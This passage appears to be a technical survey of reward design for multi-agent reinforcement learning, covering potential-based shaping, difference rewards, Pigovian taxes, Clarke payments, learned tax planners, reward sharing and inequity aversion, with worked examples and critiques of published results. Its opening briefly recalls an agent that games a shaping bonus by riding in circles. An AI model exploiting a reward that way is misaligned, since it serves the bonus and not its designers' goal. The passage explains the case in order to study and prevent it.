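Potential-based shaping is meant to help agents learn without changing their goal, whereas the difference reward gives them a new one. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced shaping of this kind in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), because carelessly chosen bonuses can teach agents the wrong behavior. Devlin and colleagues recall a well-known case in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a destination got a bonus for staying balanced, and learned to ride in circles and collect the bonus forever.

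In potential-based shaping, the designer gives each state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, which says how promising the state looks. On moving from state s to state s′, the agent receives an extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. The agent gains when it moves to a more promising state and loses when it moves back, so riding in circles earns nothing. Over a whole episode the intermediate terms cancel:

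(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = −Φ(s₀)

The total bonus depends only on where the agent started, which is the same for every policy, so the best policy stays the best. In episodes that end, this works only if the final state has a potential of zero, because otherwise the agent keeps its last bonus.

With several agents, the guarantee concerns Nash equilibria, which are combinations of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, proved that shaping does not change these equilibria, because it shifts all of an agent's possible returns by the same amount. The proof does not establish which equilibrium the agents will reach, or whether they will reach one.

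Devlin and Kudenko used a small game to show how much the choice of potential affects what agents learn. One agent first chooses between a safe outcome worth 9 and a gamble in which both agents get 10 if they then pick the same action and −10 if they don't. Without shaping, the agents learned the outcome worth 10 in 72% of cases. This rose to 100% with a potential that favoured matching and fell to 0% with one that favoured mismatching. The misled agents learned to take the safe 9, which is also an equilibrium, rather than to mismatch, which is not. When the agents received similar bonuses that were not potential-based, they did learn to mismatch.

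### Why shaping moved selfish herders

This makes one of Mannion and colleagues' pasture results puzzling. They rewarded some agents for their own profit and shaped that reward with a potential equal to the counterfactual G(z₋ᵢ), a method Devlin and colleagues had proposed for agents that receive the group reward. The method uses the same information as the difference reward, but gives the agent a bonus for being in states where the others do well. These self-interested agents reached 97.1% of the optimum in the one-step game and 79.5% in the twelve-step game.

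In theory that should not last, because the pasture game has only one equilibrium, in which every agent grazes six animals, and shaping does not remove it. Shaping can steer agents towards a better equilibrium where a game has more than one, as in Devlin and Kudenko's game.

The other potentials in the experiment offer a clue. All the agents in this table learned from their own profit plus the shaping reward.

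| Potential favours | Changes as others act? | One step | Twelve steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| (no shaping) | | $51,617 | $49,282 |
| Having four animals | No | $52,456 | $49,238 |
| Having six animals | No | $50,630 | $49,210 |
| Having animals while there is spare grass | Yes | $71,393 | $76,922 |
| States where the others do well (counterfactual) | Yes | $77,691 | $63,622 |

The fixed potentials had almost no effect, as the theory predicts. This also suggests that the final potential was zero, as required, because otherwise agents would have kept the bonus for having four animals, which would have outweighed the profit from grazing more. Only the potentials that depend on other agents' behaviour made a large difference.

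*Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) extended the guarantee to potentials that change during training. The bonus for entering a state and the later deduction for leaving it must use the same value so that they cancel. But a Q-learning agent updates its table before the deduction arrives, combining the bonus it has just received with an estimate of the deduction built up over earlier episodes. If the other agents are doing better than they used to, the bonus is larger than the estimated deduction and the update includes a net reward for whatever action the agent took, while if they are doing worse, it includes a net penalty.

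This would tend to make agents stick with their current choices while the group does well, and it could easily hide the few hundred dollars that an extra animal brings. The agents also explored less and made smaller corrections as training went on, with both rates falling to about a seventh of their starting values by the end. The agents may have stopped changing before they discovered that they could earn more by overgrazing.

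If this explanation is right, the 97.1% is a temporary effect of slow learning and should disappear with more experience. The drop to 79.5% in the twelve-step game is consistent with this, because agents there made twelve times as many choices, but the result for the spare-grass potential is not, because its total was higher with twelve steps. Mannion and colleagues did not test the cause. Training the same agents for much longer would be a simple check.

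The counterfactual potential was also much weaker in the game with nine pastures. It raised the total only from 6.26 to 6.44 for agents learning from their own reward, and from 7.23 to 7.71 for agents learning from the group reward. Both results were far below the 9.68 achieved with the difference reward.

Handwritten hints could do better than that, or much worse. A potential that assigned each herd its place in the best arrangement brought agents trained on their own reward to 11.74, but only because the designer had already solved the problem. Mannion and colleagues tried a vaguer hint, that the middle pasture is a good place to be. With group reward, it gave 10.50 when they attached it to the state of being there. When they attached it to the action of going there, nearly all the herds went, and the total fell to 0.47.

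### Several objectives at once

A group often has more than one aim. *Reward shaping for knowledge-based multi-objective multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Mannion, Devlin and colleagues, 2018) tested the three rewards on a beach game with two conflicting aims. The group had to get the right number of tourists on each of five stretches of beach and an even mix of two types of tourist on each.

When two aims conflict, there is a set of Pareto-optimal outcomes rather than a single best one. In each, the group can improve on one aim only by doing worse on the other. The game is small enough to list all of these outcomes, so Mannion and colleagues could check how many the agents reached at least once in 50 runs.

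| Reward | 50 tourists (12 optimal outcomes) | 100 tourists (19 optimal outcomes) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference reward | 12 | 16 |
| Group reward with a hint to go to the middle | 10 | 0 |
| Group reward | 0 | 0 |
| Own reward | 0 | 0 |

An outcome counts here if the agents reached it once in any run, which is much easier than settling on it. The gap is still striking, because agents trained on the group reward never reached one. It is smaller on a measure of how closely each run approached the full set of optimal outcomes. The difference reward scored over 99% of the maximum in both games, while the group reward scored 72% with 50 tourists and 64% with 100.

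The second test was a power-station problem with ten generators. Nine agents each set one generator's output for every hour of a day, aiming to keep down fuel costs and emissions, and the tenth generator made up the shortfall. As before, the counterfactual replaced an agent's action with its previous one, so its generator's output stayed at the last hour's level.

| Reward | Fuel cost | Emissions |
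|---|---|---|
| Own reward | $4.11 million | 2,883,000 lb |
| Group reward | $2.76 million | 391,000 lb |
| Difference reward | $2.66 million | 333,000 lb |

As on the single pasture, most of the improvement came from changing the goal. The group reward alone gave 93% of the saving in cost and 98% of the cut in emissions. The agents' own reward had an extra handicap here, because it left out the penalty for pushing the tenth generator past its limits. Agents with the difference reward, which estimates each agent's contribution, again learned faster, and they adapted soonest when a random generator failed halfway through training. A genetic algorithm that optimized the whole schedule at once still did better than any of the learning agents, with costs about 5% lower and emissions about 7% lower than under the difference reward.

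Mannion and colleagues also proved that, in any state, the difference reward ranks an agent's actions in the same order as the group reward does, for each aim separately. The proof covers immediate rewards in games without chance. It doesn't show that difference rewards preserve a game's equilibria, as potential-based shaping does, and Devlin and colleagues point out that there must be games in which a difference reward changes them.

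Difference rewards can be hard to calculate in practice because the designer needs an exact formula for the group's result, a record of every agent's state and action, and a central system that sends each agent its own reward. The pasture, beach and power station examples all have such a formula. Without one, the designer has to use a learned estimate of the counterfactual, which can be wrong.

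## Charging each agent for the harm it does to others

A difference reward replaces the reward an agent earns in the game. A designer can instead let the agent keep its own reward and charge it for its externality, the effect on others that its reward leaves out. The economist Arthur Pigou proposed taxing harm to others at its full cost and subsidizing actions that benefit them, and carbon taxes follow the same idea. For a fifth animal on the full pasture, the Pigovian tax would be $1,140, more than the owner's gain of $925.

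Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper (2025), in *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a tax authority needs enough information to price the harm accurately, as well as the power to collect the tax. The main alternative is cap-and-trade, where the authority sets only the total amount of the harmful activity allowed. For example, it could issue 80 grazing permits and let herders buy and sell them.

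### The tax inside the difference reward

A difference reward can amount to a Pigovian tax. Suppose the group's result G is the sum of all the agents' rewards, and an absent agent earns nothing. Splitting G into agent i's reward and everyone else's then gives

Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ) = Rᵢ(z) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ [Rⱼ(z) − Rⱼ(z₋ᵢ)]

The first term on the right is the agent's own reward. The sum is its net effect on everyone else, which works as a tax when negative and a subsidy when positive. The herder with five animals earns $4,925 and costs the others $1,140, so its difference reward is $3,785, the same as before.

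Whether a difference reward penalizes an agent for the harm it does to others depends on what the designer counts in the global reward, G. In the game with nine pastures, each agent's own reward was the value of its whole pasture, but G counted each pasture only once, however many herds were on it. So G was not the sum of the agents' rewards, and the difference reward penalized agents for lowering the value of pastures rather than for harming other herds.

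### The Clarke payment

Economists reached nearly the same formula while working on a different problem, which was how to make a group decision when only the members know what each option is worth to them, and might lie about it. The study of rules for this is called mechanism design. In a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, each agent reports how much it values each option, and the mechanism picks the option with the highest total. Each agent then makes a payment. Under the rule named after Edward Clarke, the payment is

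pᵢ = (the best total the others could get without i) − (the total the others get now)

In an auction where three bidders value a painting at $100, $70 and $50, the first bidder wins and pays $70, because without that bidder the painting would have gone to the second, who values it at $70. The losers pay nothing, because their presence doesn't change who gets the painting.

An agent's net gain is the value it gets minus its payment, which equals the total value for everyone minus the best total the others could get without it. The agent's report doesn't affect the second term, so the agent can gain only by raising the total, and it does best by reporting truthfully. By the same logic, a difference reward gives an agent a reason to help the group.

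The Clarke payment and the difference reward differ in how the other agents respond if one agent leaves. Take a herder with four animals on a pasture that holds exactly 80. If it left, the other nineteen herders could replace its animals with their own and earn $80,000 instead of $76,000. The herder's Clarke payment is therefore $4,000, which is its entire profit and leaves it with zero. The difference reward is calculated as if the others kept only the animals they have, so it is $4,000. Adding a fifth animal costs the herder $215 under either rule, so the incentive is the same. A designer who only wants to train agents can ignore the $4,000 difference between the rules, but agents paying real money would presumably care about it.

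### A planner that learns the taxes

In most games nobody can write down the harm an action does. Hua, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal "Pigovian Tax" in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, hand the job to an additional learning agent called the tax planner. Their method is called LOPT, and a revised paper, *LOPT* (2025), appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Each time step goes as follows:

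1. The agents act, and the game gives each one its reward.
2. The planner sees the whole state, every agent's action and reward, and the balance of a "bank" that holds unspent tax.
3. It sets a tax rate θᵢ and an allowance rate δᵢ for each agent, and decides how much of the bank to release.
4. Each agent learns from its reward after tax and allowance.

Leaving the bank aside, the amount added to agent i's reward is

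Fᵢ = −θᵢrᵢ + δᵢ Σⱼ θⱼrⱼ

The first part takes a share of what the agent has just earned, and the second gives it a share of everyone's tax. If one agent earns 10 and another loses 1, the planner might tax the first agent at 30% and give the 3 it collects to the second agent. They would then learn from rewards of 7 and 2, and the total would still be 9.

The planner's reward is the total that all the agents earn in the game. It learns by trial and error which rates raise that total, and it never calculates how much harm any agent did.

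The tax is a percentage of reward, so an agent that earns no reward is not taxed. In Cleanup, an agent that stands in the field while the river fills with waste is not taxed until it eats an apple. The bank partly makes up for the difference in timing, since the planner can tax apples now and reward cleaning later.

### Two problems with the formula

Hua and colleagues also give a formula for the ideal tax, which the planner is supposed to approximate. They define an agent's externality as

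Eᵢ = Q*(s, a*) − Q(s, a*₋ᵢ, aᵢ)

Here Q* is the total discounted reward when every agent takes its best action for the group. The second term is the total when agent i takes a different action and the others keep their best actions. The method then adds Eᵢ to agent i's reward.

As printed, the formula rewards harm. If an action loses the group 10 points, Eᵢ is +10 and the agent gets a bonus of 10. This is almost certainly a mistake, because the proof of the paper's first theorem sets the tax rate to Eᵢ divided by the agent's reward, which subtracts Eᵢ from that reward.

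Changing the sign doesn't fully fix the formula. A Pigovian tax should equal the harm to others, but Eᵢ is the loss to the whole group, which is smaller because the agent's own gain offsets part of that harm.

Suppose that in a Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the lone cooperator gets 0. When one of two cooperators defects, it gains 2 and the other player loses 3, so the group loses 1. The table shows what a player gets if defecting always carries the same tax or bonus.

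| Added to reward for defecting | Defect against a cooperator | Cooperate with a cooperator | Defect against a defector | Cooperate with a defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| +1 (formula as printed) | 6 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| −1 (the group's loss) | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| −3 (harm to the other player) | 2 | 3 | −2 | 0 |

With a tax of 1, a player still does better by defecting against a cooperator. With a tax of 3, cooperating is better whatever the other player does.

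More generally, if an action benefits the agent by g and harms the others by h, a tax equal to the group's net loss, h − g, leaves the agent with 2g − h. The tax deters the agent only if the harm is more than twice the gain. A herder taxed this way on its fifth animal would pay $215 and still be $710 better off.

In Hua and colleagues' own example of a Prisoner's Dilemma, the tax makes cooperation the better choice, though this depends on the payoffs. In the version that Leibo and colleagues used, where a lone defector gets 4, defecting raises a player's payoff by 1 and lowers the other player's by 3. A tax equal to the group's loss of 2 is then enough to make cooperation better. But the proof of the second LOPT theorem requires every selfish action to have a lower payoff after tax than the action that is best for the group. With the payoffs in the table, that requires a tax of more than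 2, and the formula gives only 1.

This weakens the claim that the learned taxes measure each agent's externality, but it doesn't invalidate the experiments, since the planner learns from the total reward and doesn't use the formula.

### Escape Room

The first test was Escape Room, which Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*. As in the later version Mohamed and colleagues used, an agent loses 1 point for pulling the lever and gains 10 for standing at the open door. In the original, M of the N agents must pull in the same step to open the door, and the episode ends when an agent leaves. If fewer than M pull, any agent that changed position loses 1 point.

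The best outcome is for exactly M agents to pull the lever and the rest to leave at once, for a total of 10(N − M) − M points. That total is 9 for two agents with one at the lever, and 8 for three agents with two at the lever. Hua and colleagues give these optima as 8 and 9 respectively, so they seem to have swapped the two numbers. For five agents with two at the lever, the formula gives 28, which matches the optimum in *IQ-Flow* (Guresti, Vanlioglu and Ure, 2023).

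LOPT agents quickly reached the optimum in both games and finished in a single step. Independent learners failed completely. Agents with an extra action for giving reward to others did better, but their results were erratic and fell short of the optimum. Yang and colleagues had explained that such an action is hard to learn because a gift changes the recipient's behaviour only after many learning updates, usually several episodes later, so the giver sees no return on it within the same episode.

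In its developers' tests, LIO came close to the optimum. Each LIO agent learns a separate rule for giving rewards to the others. After the recipients have learned from these rewards, the agent plays again and adjusts the rule according to how much its own game reward changed. Hua and colleagues found that LIO agents sometimes went back to defecting, while LOPT agents did not.

LOPT's learning rate in this test was ten times that of LIO and the independent learners, so its speed is weak evidence that the tax helps. The comparison also leaves out the methods most similar to LOPT, in which a central designer learns how much to reward each agent. *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) had introduced one such method. Both that method and IQ-Flow reached the optimum of 28 with five agents, and IQ-Flow reached it faster.

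The planner learned to tax the agent that left through the door and reward the one that pulled the lever. Pulling the lever has a large positive externality. In the two-agent game, the door agent gets 10 if the other agent pulls and −1 if it doesn't, so pulling is worth 11 points to the door agent. Hua and colleagues describe the agent that leaves as causing a negative externality, but walking through an open door takes nothing from the agent at the lever.

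A full subsidy of 11 would turn the puller's −1 into 10. The difference reward would also give the door agent 10, because the group's total falls from 9 to −1 if either agent is missing. The two agents' rewards would then add up to 20 in a game that paid out 9. This doesn't matter if the rewards are only used for training, but a real subsidy would need money from outside. LOPT's planner funds its subsidies by taxing the winner, so the scheme is closer to redistribution than to a tax on harm. It also needs much less than 11, because once the other agent is heading for the door, a subsidy of slightly more than 1 makes pulling better than staying put.

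### Cleanup

Hua and colleagues then tested LOPT in Cleanup, with two agents on small maps for 50 steps and with five agents on a larger map for the usual 1,000 steps. They report most of the results as learning curves.

On the smallest map, 7 by 7 squares, LOPT and most of the other methods, including independent learners trained with PPO, came close to the best possible total, so this map was a weak test. With only two agents and fast-growing apples, a selfish agent probably gets to eat many of the apples its own cleaning produces.

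The methods' performance differed more on the 10 by 10 map, where apples grew more slowly and the river had to be cleaner. LOPT again came close to the optimum. LIO didn't learn efficient behaviour on either map when agents were free to turn around. Inequity aversion did well on the small map but much worse on the larger one, where it fell behind the independent learners.

In a test with five agents, Hua and colleagues compared LOPT with PPO and with two methods that reward agents for influence over others or for curiosity about them. LOPT achieved the highest total reward.

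In the episode described in detail, three of the five agents began by cleaning the river, while the other two harvested throughout. One of the three kept cleaning full time, and the other two began splitting their time between cleaning and harvesting. The full-time harvesters paid heavy taxes, and the full-time cleaner received large allowances. The part-timers received allowances when they cleaned and paid taxes when they harvested.

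This is the same division of labour that appeared without taxes in other experiments, except that here the cleaner gets paid. The payment makes the cleaner better off only if agents really transfer their earnings, which gives the cleaner a share of the harvest. If the tax only shapes learning, the full-time cleaner still ends the episode with no apples and a score of zero in the game.

Hua and colleagues left out an important control, which is to drop the planner and give every agent the total reward that the planner is meant to increase. On the single pasture, doing so achieved nearly all of the improvement. Without this baseline, it is unclear from their results how much the individual taxes add. IQ-Flow provides some indirect evidence that learned incentives can add something, at least when the designer has already been trained. In two-player Cleanup, Guresti and colleagues found that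 incentives from such a designer did significantly better than a shared reward.

### A subsidy for the detour

A much cruder payment can also work. Helou (2026), in *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning*, simulated one agent moving along a line towards a goal. It has three actions:

- The fast action covers ground quickly and causes a lot of pollution.
- The slow action causes less.
- The detour costs the agent something but removes pollution that has already built up.

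Pollution carries over from step to step and lowers the reward of a second party, the principal, both along the way and at the end. The agent learns by Q-learning from its own reward, which depends only on reaching the goal quickly.

Without payments, the agent overwhelmingly chose the fast action, and pollution accumulated. Helou then had the principal pay a fixed subsidy for each detour, whatever the level of pollution. The agent began to take detours early in the episode, which reduced the final pollution and raised the combined reward of agent and principal. The subsidy cancels out of that sum because the principal pays what the agent receives, so the improvement came entirely from the change in behaviour.

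Helou set the subsidy to make up for what the agent loses by taking the detour, whereas a Pigovian subsidy would equal the benefit to the principal. Helou's subsidy is smaller, and the principal can find the right amount without a model of the harm. In Helou's more general method, the principal offers different payments for an action and observes how often the agent takes it, narrowing the range until it finds the smallest payment that works. The principal then uses what it has learned to steer the agent. Helou proves that the average loss of welfare shrinks towards zero over time if the agent learns well enough and keeps visiting every state.

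The simulation has only one learner, so it contains no dilemma between agents. A fixed subsidy could also be wasteful when there is little pollution to remove. Danassis, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2023), in *AI-driven Prices for Externalities and Sustainability in Production Markets*, studied a market with many buyers and sellers, where a learning policymaker set prices that accounted for externalities. When resources were scarce, the policymaker sustained them significantly better than the ordinary market equilibrium did.

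### How much of its own reward an agent can keep

Agents can also take on part of the harm they do by agreeing to share their rewards, without anyone estimating the harm. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, measured how much sharing a game requires. Each of n agents keeps a share s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others, so that it learns from

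R′ᵢ = sRᵢ + ((1 − s)/(n − 1)) Σⱼ≠ᵢ Rⱼ

The agents are selfish at s = 1, while at s = 1/n each receives an equal share of the total reward, which is the same as a group reward. The self-interest level is the largest s at which every agent prefers to cooperate.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1, the level is 0.6. A player that keeps 60% of its reward gets 3 whether it cooperates with a cooperator or defects against it, and a player that keeps more does better by defecting. The level is much lower in the pasture. A herder that keeps a share s gains 925s from its fifth animal and loses 60(1 − s) from what it receives from the others, so it does not add the animal only if it keeps less than about 6.1%, which is barely more than the 5% it would keep under equal sharing.

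This calculation isn't possible for longer games, so Willis and colleagues estimated the level by training agents with PPO. They started with one selfish agent and added more until the game was full. In their seven-player version of Harvest, groups of two to four kept the apples growing, but groups of five or more stripped the patches. Willis and colleagues then made the agents share a little more at each stage and looked for the point at which the group recovered. The table gives the average total reward over five training runs for values near that point.

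| Share kept | Harvest | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 208 | |
| 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 524 | 4,289 |
| 0.18 | | 4,313 |

They put the self-interest level at 0.29 to 0.33 for Harvest and 0.25 to 0.29 for Cleanup. With seven agents, an equal share would be 0.14, so agents could keep about twice that. An agent in Harvest could value its own apple at about two and a half times a neighbour's, and an agent in Cleanup could value its own at about twice a neighbour's.

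The change in Harvest is abrupt and clear. The Cleanup estimate is less certain because it depends on the significance threshold. Willis and colleagues counted a result as worse than the best one if the p-value was below 0.1, and keeping 0.29 had a p-value of 0.06. At the more common threshold of 0.05, the Cleanup estimate would rise to the same range as the Harvest estimate.

The level also depends on where the agents start. When Willis and colleagues started with agents that had only played alone, groups still learned to cooperate, though more slowly, when they kept slightly more than the estimated level. The published figures therefore describe how much sharing a group needs to unlearn selfish habits, and it may need less to avoid forming them.

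In these runs, agents that kept the estimated share did better than agents that shared everything equally. Willis and colleagues suggest that an agent can more easily see what its actions achieved when it keeps more of its own reward. Sharing at a fixed rate does not remove this credit problem. Even the cooperative groups in Harvest collected fewer apples than a single agent did on its own, and all seven agents would have been better off if six had stayed out of the way and let the seventh harvest.

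Sharing did not improve results in a third game, Externality Mushrooms, which has five players. A red mushroom gives 1 point to whoever eats it, and a green one gives 2 points divided among everybody, or 0.4 each. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so an agent that eats green ones gains later, when the others eat the new ones. Even a selfish agent does better that way in the long run, so the game only looks like a dilemma. Agents that had learned with fewer players discovered this, but agents that started in the full game never did and ate almost nothing but red mushrooms. They failed to trace a delayed benefit to its cause, a problem that a tax or a sharing rule does not address.

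## Signals based on other agents' rewards and actions

Taxes and sharing rules change an agent's external reward. An agent can also base an intrinsic reward on the other agents' rewards, their actions or their effect on its own future. Some of these signals differ from environmental impact but are easy to confuse with it, because they also describe how agents affect one another. For example, an agent can earn more than its neighbours without harming them, or change their actions without helping them.

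Suppose two of five agents in Cleanup finish an episode with no apples. One spent the episode cleaning the river, and the other stood still. They have the same score, even though the other three agents ate apples that would not have grown without the cleaner. A signal that measures contribution has to give the cleaner and the idle agent different values.

### Envy and guilt

In laboratory games, people often give up money to avoid an unequal outcome. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt modelled this in 1999 by subtracting penalties for inequality from a player's payoff. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* extended their model to games with many steps. Agent i learns from

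uᵢ = rᵢ − (α/(N − 1)) Σⱼ≠ᵢ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − (β/(N − 1)) Σⱼ≠ᵢ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0)

Here r is the reward from the game and e is a running total of an agent's recent rewards. The α term penalizes the agent for being behind other agents, and the β term penalizes it for being ahead. Hughes and colleagues loosely call these penalties envy and guilt.

Agents rarely earn rewards at the same moment, so comparing single steps would make little sense. The running total gets around this:

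eᵢ(t) = γλeᵢ(t − 1) + rᵢ(t)

where γ is the discount factor and λ is a constant that makes older rewards fade. Each agent calculates its own penalties, but it has to see every other agent's running total at every step to do so.

The best results came with an envy weight α of 5 and a guilt weight β of 0.05. Even this small guilt weight matters, because the penalty recurs at every step until the gap closes. Suppose the running total keeps 95% of its value from one step to the next, and one of five agents eats an apple while the others eat nothing. The apple contributes 1 to the eater's total at the first step, 0.95 at the second, 0.90 at the third and so on, which sums to 20. The eater's guilt penalties add up to 0.05 × 20 = 1, which cancels the value of the apple. A neighbour with the envy term loses 5/4 × 20 = 25.

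This gives envious agents a strong reason to use the fining beam, because an agent they hit is no longer ahead.

Hughes and colleagues tested the two terms separately. In Cleanup, when groups of five agents had the guilt term, two agents consistently cleaned large amounts of waste, and the collective return was much higher than with independent learners. An agent that is ahead can reduce its penalty by cleaning, because the others then have more to eat. Envy did not help, since penalizing an idle agent does not make cleaning more attractive. Envy even discourages cleaning, because an envious agent's penalty increases with each apple that grows from its work and goes to another agent.

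In Harvest, envy worked better than guilt. A single envious agent among five fined the others enough to make the group's harvesting sustainable. Guilt helped only slightly. Its penalty depends on how far ahead an agent is, which changes quickly with the location of apples, so it is a noisy signal for restraint.

When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties, the benefit disappeared in both games. This suggests that inequity aversion works partly by solving the credit problem, since it turns a later loss for the group into an immediate one for the agent.

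The guilt term has two weaknesses. It works only if most of the group has it, because selfish agents can exploit the rest. An agent can also avoid the guilt penalty by not eating, since it then never gets ahead of the others. In runs by Mohamed and colleagues, agents with a strong guilt penalty harvested nothing. EMuReL reuses the inequity-aversion formula, so these weaknesses matter for it too.

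### Altruism and fairness together

Inequity aversion compares past rewards. In a method posted in July 2026 (though laid out for a 2022 conference), Wei and colleagues, in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, use future returns and combine fairness with concern for the others' success. With two agents, each learns to maximize

u = (αRₛᵉₗᶠ^ρ + (1 − α)Rₒₜₕₑᵣ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

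R is an agent's discounted return from the current step onwards. The selfishness coefficient α is the weight on the agent's own return, and ρ sets how strongly unequal returns are penalized. At ρ = 1, the formula is a plain weighted average, and lower values penalize inequality more. (The paper gives 0 as the value at which agents ignore inequality, which doesn't match the formula.) The designer has to give each agent the others' rewards.

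The table shows why neither part is enough on its own. In this example, two agents have 200 apples to divide and α is 0.3, the value used in the main experiments.

| Own return | Other's return | Utility with ρ = 1 | Utility with ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0 | 200 | 140 | 34 |
| 200 | 0 | 60 | 0.5 |

With altruism alone, an agent does best when the other gets everything, so one agent may clean permanently while the other eats. Adding fairness makes both agents prefer an equal split.

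Wei and colleagues trained pairs of agents on a harder version of Cleanup in which the cleaning beam failed half the time. Both agents learned to clean in nine of ten trials with the new method and in two of ten with inequity aversion. When agents were trained on their own reward or the group's reward, one of the pair always did all the cleaning. The collective return per step was 0.31 with the new method, 0.18 with group reward, 0.14 with inequity aversion and 0.12 with own reward.

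Changing one coefficient at a time gave results consistent with the table. Agents cleaned more as α fell, but when α was very small, rewards and work were divided much less equally among them. Lowering ρ made both divisions more equal without changing the total amount of cleaning.

In Harvest, agents earned 0.72 per step with the new method, against 0.58 with group reward and 0.49 with own reward. Most of the benefit came from altruism, since the agents' returns were already nearly equal. The Harvest comparison used only one random seed. The main comparisons in both games had only two agents, so they are weak evidence about larger groups.

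### Judging others by one's own rewards

Outside a simulation, an agent usually can't see what others' experiences are worth to them. Mohamed and colleagues designed self-referenced preferences for this case. During training, each agent sees the others' observations and actions but not their rewards. It then proceeds as follows:

1. It learns a model of its own reward from its own experience, such as that eating an apple is worth 1.
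2. It applies this model to what happens to each of the other agents.
3. It puts the resulting estimates into an ordinary social preference, such as inequity aversion.

If every agent gets the same reward for the same event, a good model recovers the others' true rewards. Otherwise, it estimates the reward the agent itself would have received in their place.

An agent can use the estimates to add the social preference to its reward, or it can keep its reward unchanged and use them to change how it updates its policy. In the second case, the agent becomes more likely to repeat an action if the outcome was better than expected for the other agents as well as for itself.

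Estimates of past rewards undervalue an agent that has just cleaned the river, because the resulting apples have not grown yet. Mohamed and colleagues therefore added an optional look-ahead. The agent uses its own critic to estimate the reward it could expect from the other agent's position, and adds this to the other agent's running total.

Tests of the method used five agents in Escape Room and Clean Up and seven in Harvest. The table gives averages over eight training runs. "Benevolence" means that an agent gains when the others' average outcome rises. The method used the estimates in the policy update for benevolence, and in the reward, together with the look-ahead, for inequity aversion.

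| Agents | Escape Room, total | Clean Up, total | Clean Up, worst-off | Harvest, total | Harvest, worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | −0.3 | 248 | 5 | 211 | 28 |
| Benevolence, true rewards | 17.0 | 1,530 | 0 | 657 | 0.6 |
| Benevolence, estimates | 15.7 | 1,286 | 83 | 416 | 8.5 |
| Inequity aversion, true rewards | 17.0 | 964 | 96 | −1,935 | −771 |
| Inequity aversion, estimates | 17.0 | 1,353 | 252 | 271 | 0.3 |
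| Own reward rescaled | | | | 302 | 31 |

In Escape Room, agents using these estimates reached the optimal total of 17 or came close to it. An agent that has received the reward of 10 for walking through the open door can estimate that another agent gains the same by doing so. But the same three agents pulled the lever and lost reward for it in every episode. When Mohamed and colleagues added a record of past episodes that discounted the gains of agents who had been ahead, different agents pulled the lever in different episodes. The worst-off agent's average return rose from −1 to 1.27, and the total fell to about 13. The agents did not coordinate their turns, and exactly three of them pulled the lever in the first step only 18% of the time.

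In Clean Up, the groups with the highest total in the table had one agent that got nothing, and their two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning. Inequity aversion with estimates produced a total 12% lower, but every agent ate about a fifth of the apples, and the two poorest did 51% of the cleaning, not far above the 40% they would do under an equal split.

Under inequity aversion, agents with estimated rewards surprisingly did better than agents with true ones. The look-ahead may be the reason, since only the agents with estimates had it and it doubled their total in Clean Up. Without it, they would have collected roughly 680, less than the 964 with true rewards. But in groups of seven, agents with estimates collected 1,069 without the look-ahead and 1,006 with it, while agents with true rewards collected 345. The experimenters also tuned the strength of inequity aversion separately for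 each method, so the cause of the advantage is unclear.

Harvest was the exception, as agents with true rewards clearly produced more there. Benevolent agents collected 657 apples with true rewards and 416 with estimates. Agents with another preference, which gives fixed weights to their own and others' outcomes, collected 744 with true rewards. Mohamed and colleagues attribute the gap to poor estimates. In this game, the reward model used image features that the policy had learned for choosing actions, not for recognizing rewards, and the 50-point fine dominated what the model learned. Most agents gained little from the extra apples, though. In the benevolent groups with true rewards, one agent took about 560 of the 657.

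The last row of the table is a control that uses the preference with fixed weights but sets the weight on others to zero. The extra term therefore only rescales the agent's own reward and uses no information about other agents. These agents still collected 302 apples, and their worst-off agent had a higher return than the worst-off agent under any other method in the game. Rescaling alone thus gained 91 apples over plain PPO, which is 44% of the 205 that benevolence with estimates gained. It also did slightly better than inequity aversion with estimates, although the uncertainty ranges overlap.

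Mohamed and colleagues report this control only for Harvest. Rescaling might explain some of the gain in Clean Up, but it can't explain the gain in Escape Room, because pulling the lever lowers the agent's reward at any scale.

### Influence over what others do

An agent can also learn from the others' actions without considering anyone's rewards. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents a bonus for changing what other agents do. The bonus for agent k is

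cₖ = Σⱼ≠ₖ D_KL[p(aⱼ | aₖ, sⱼ) ‖ p(aⱼ | sⱼ)]

The first term inside the brackets is the probability of each action by agent j, given its situation and what k did. The second is the same probability averaged over all the actions k could have taken, weighted by how likely k was to take each. D_KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ, and is zero when they are identical.

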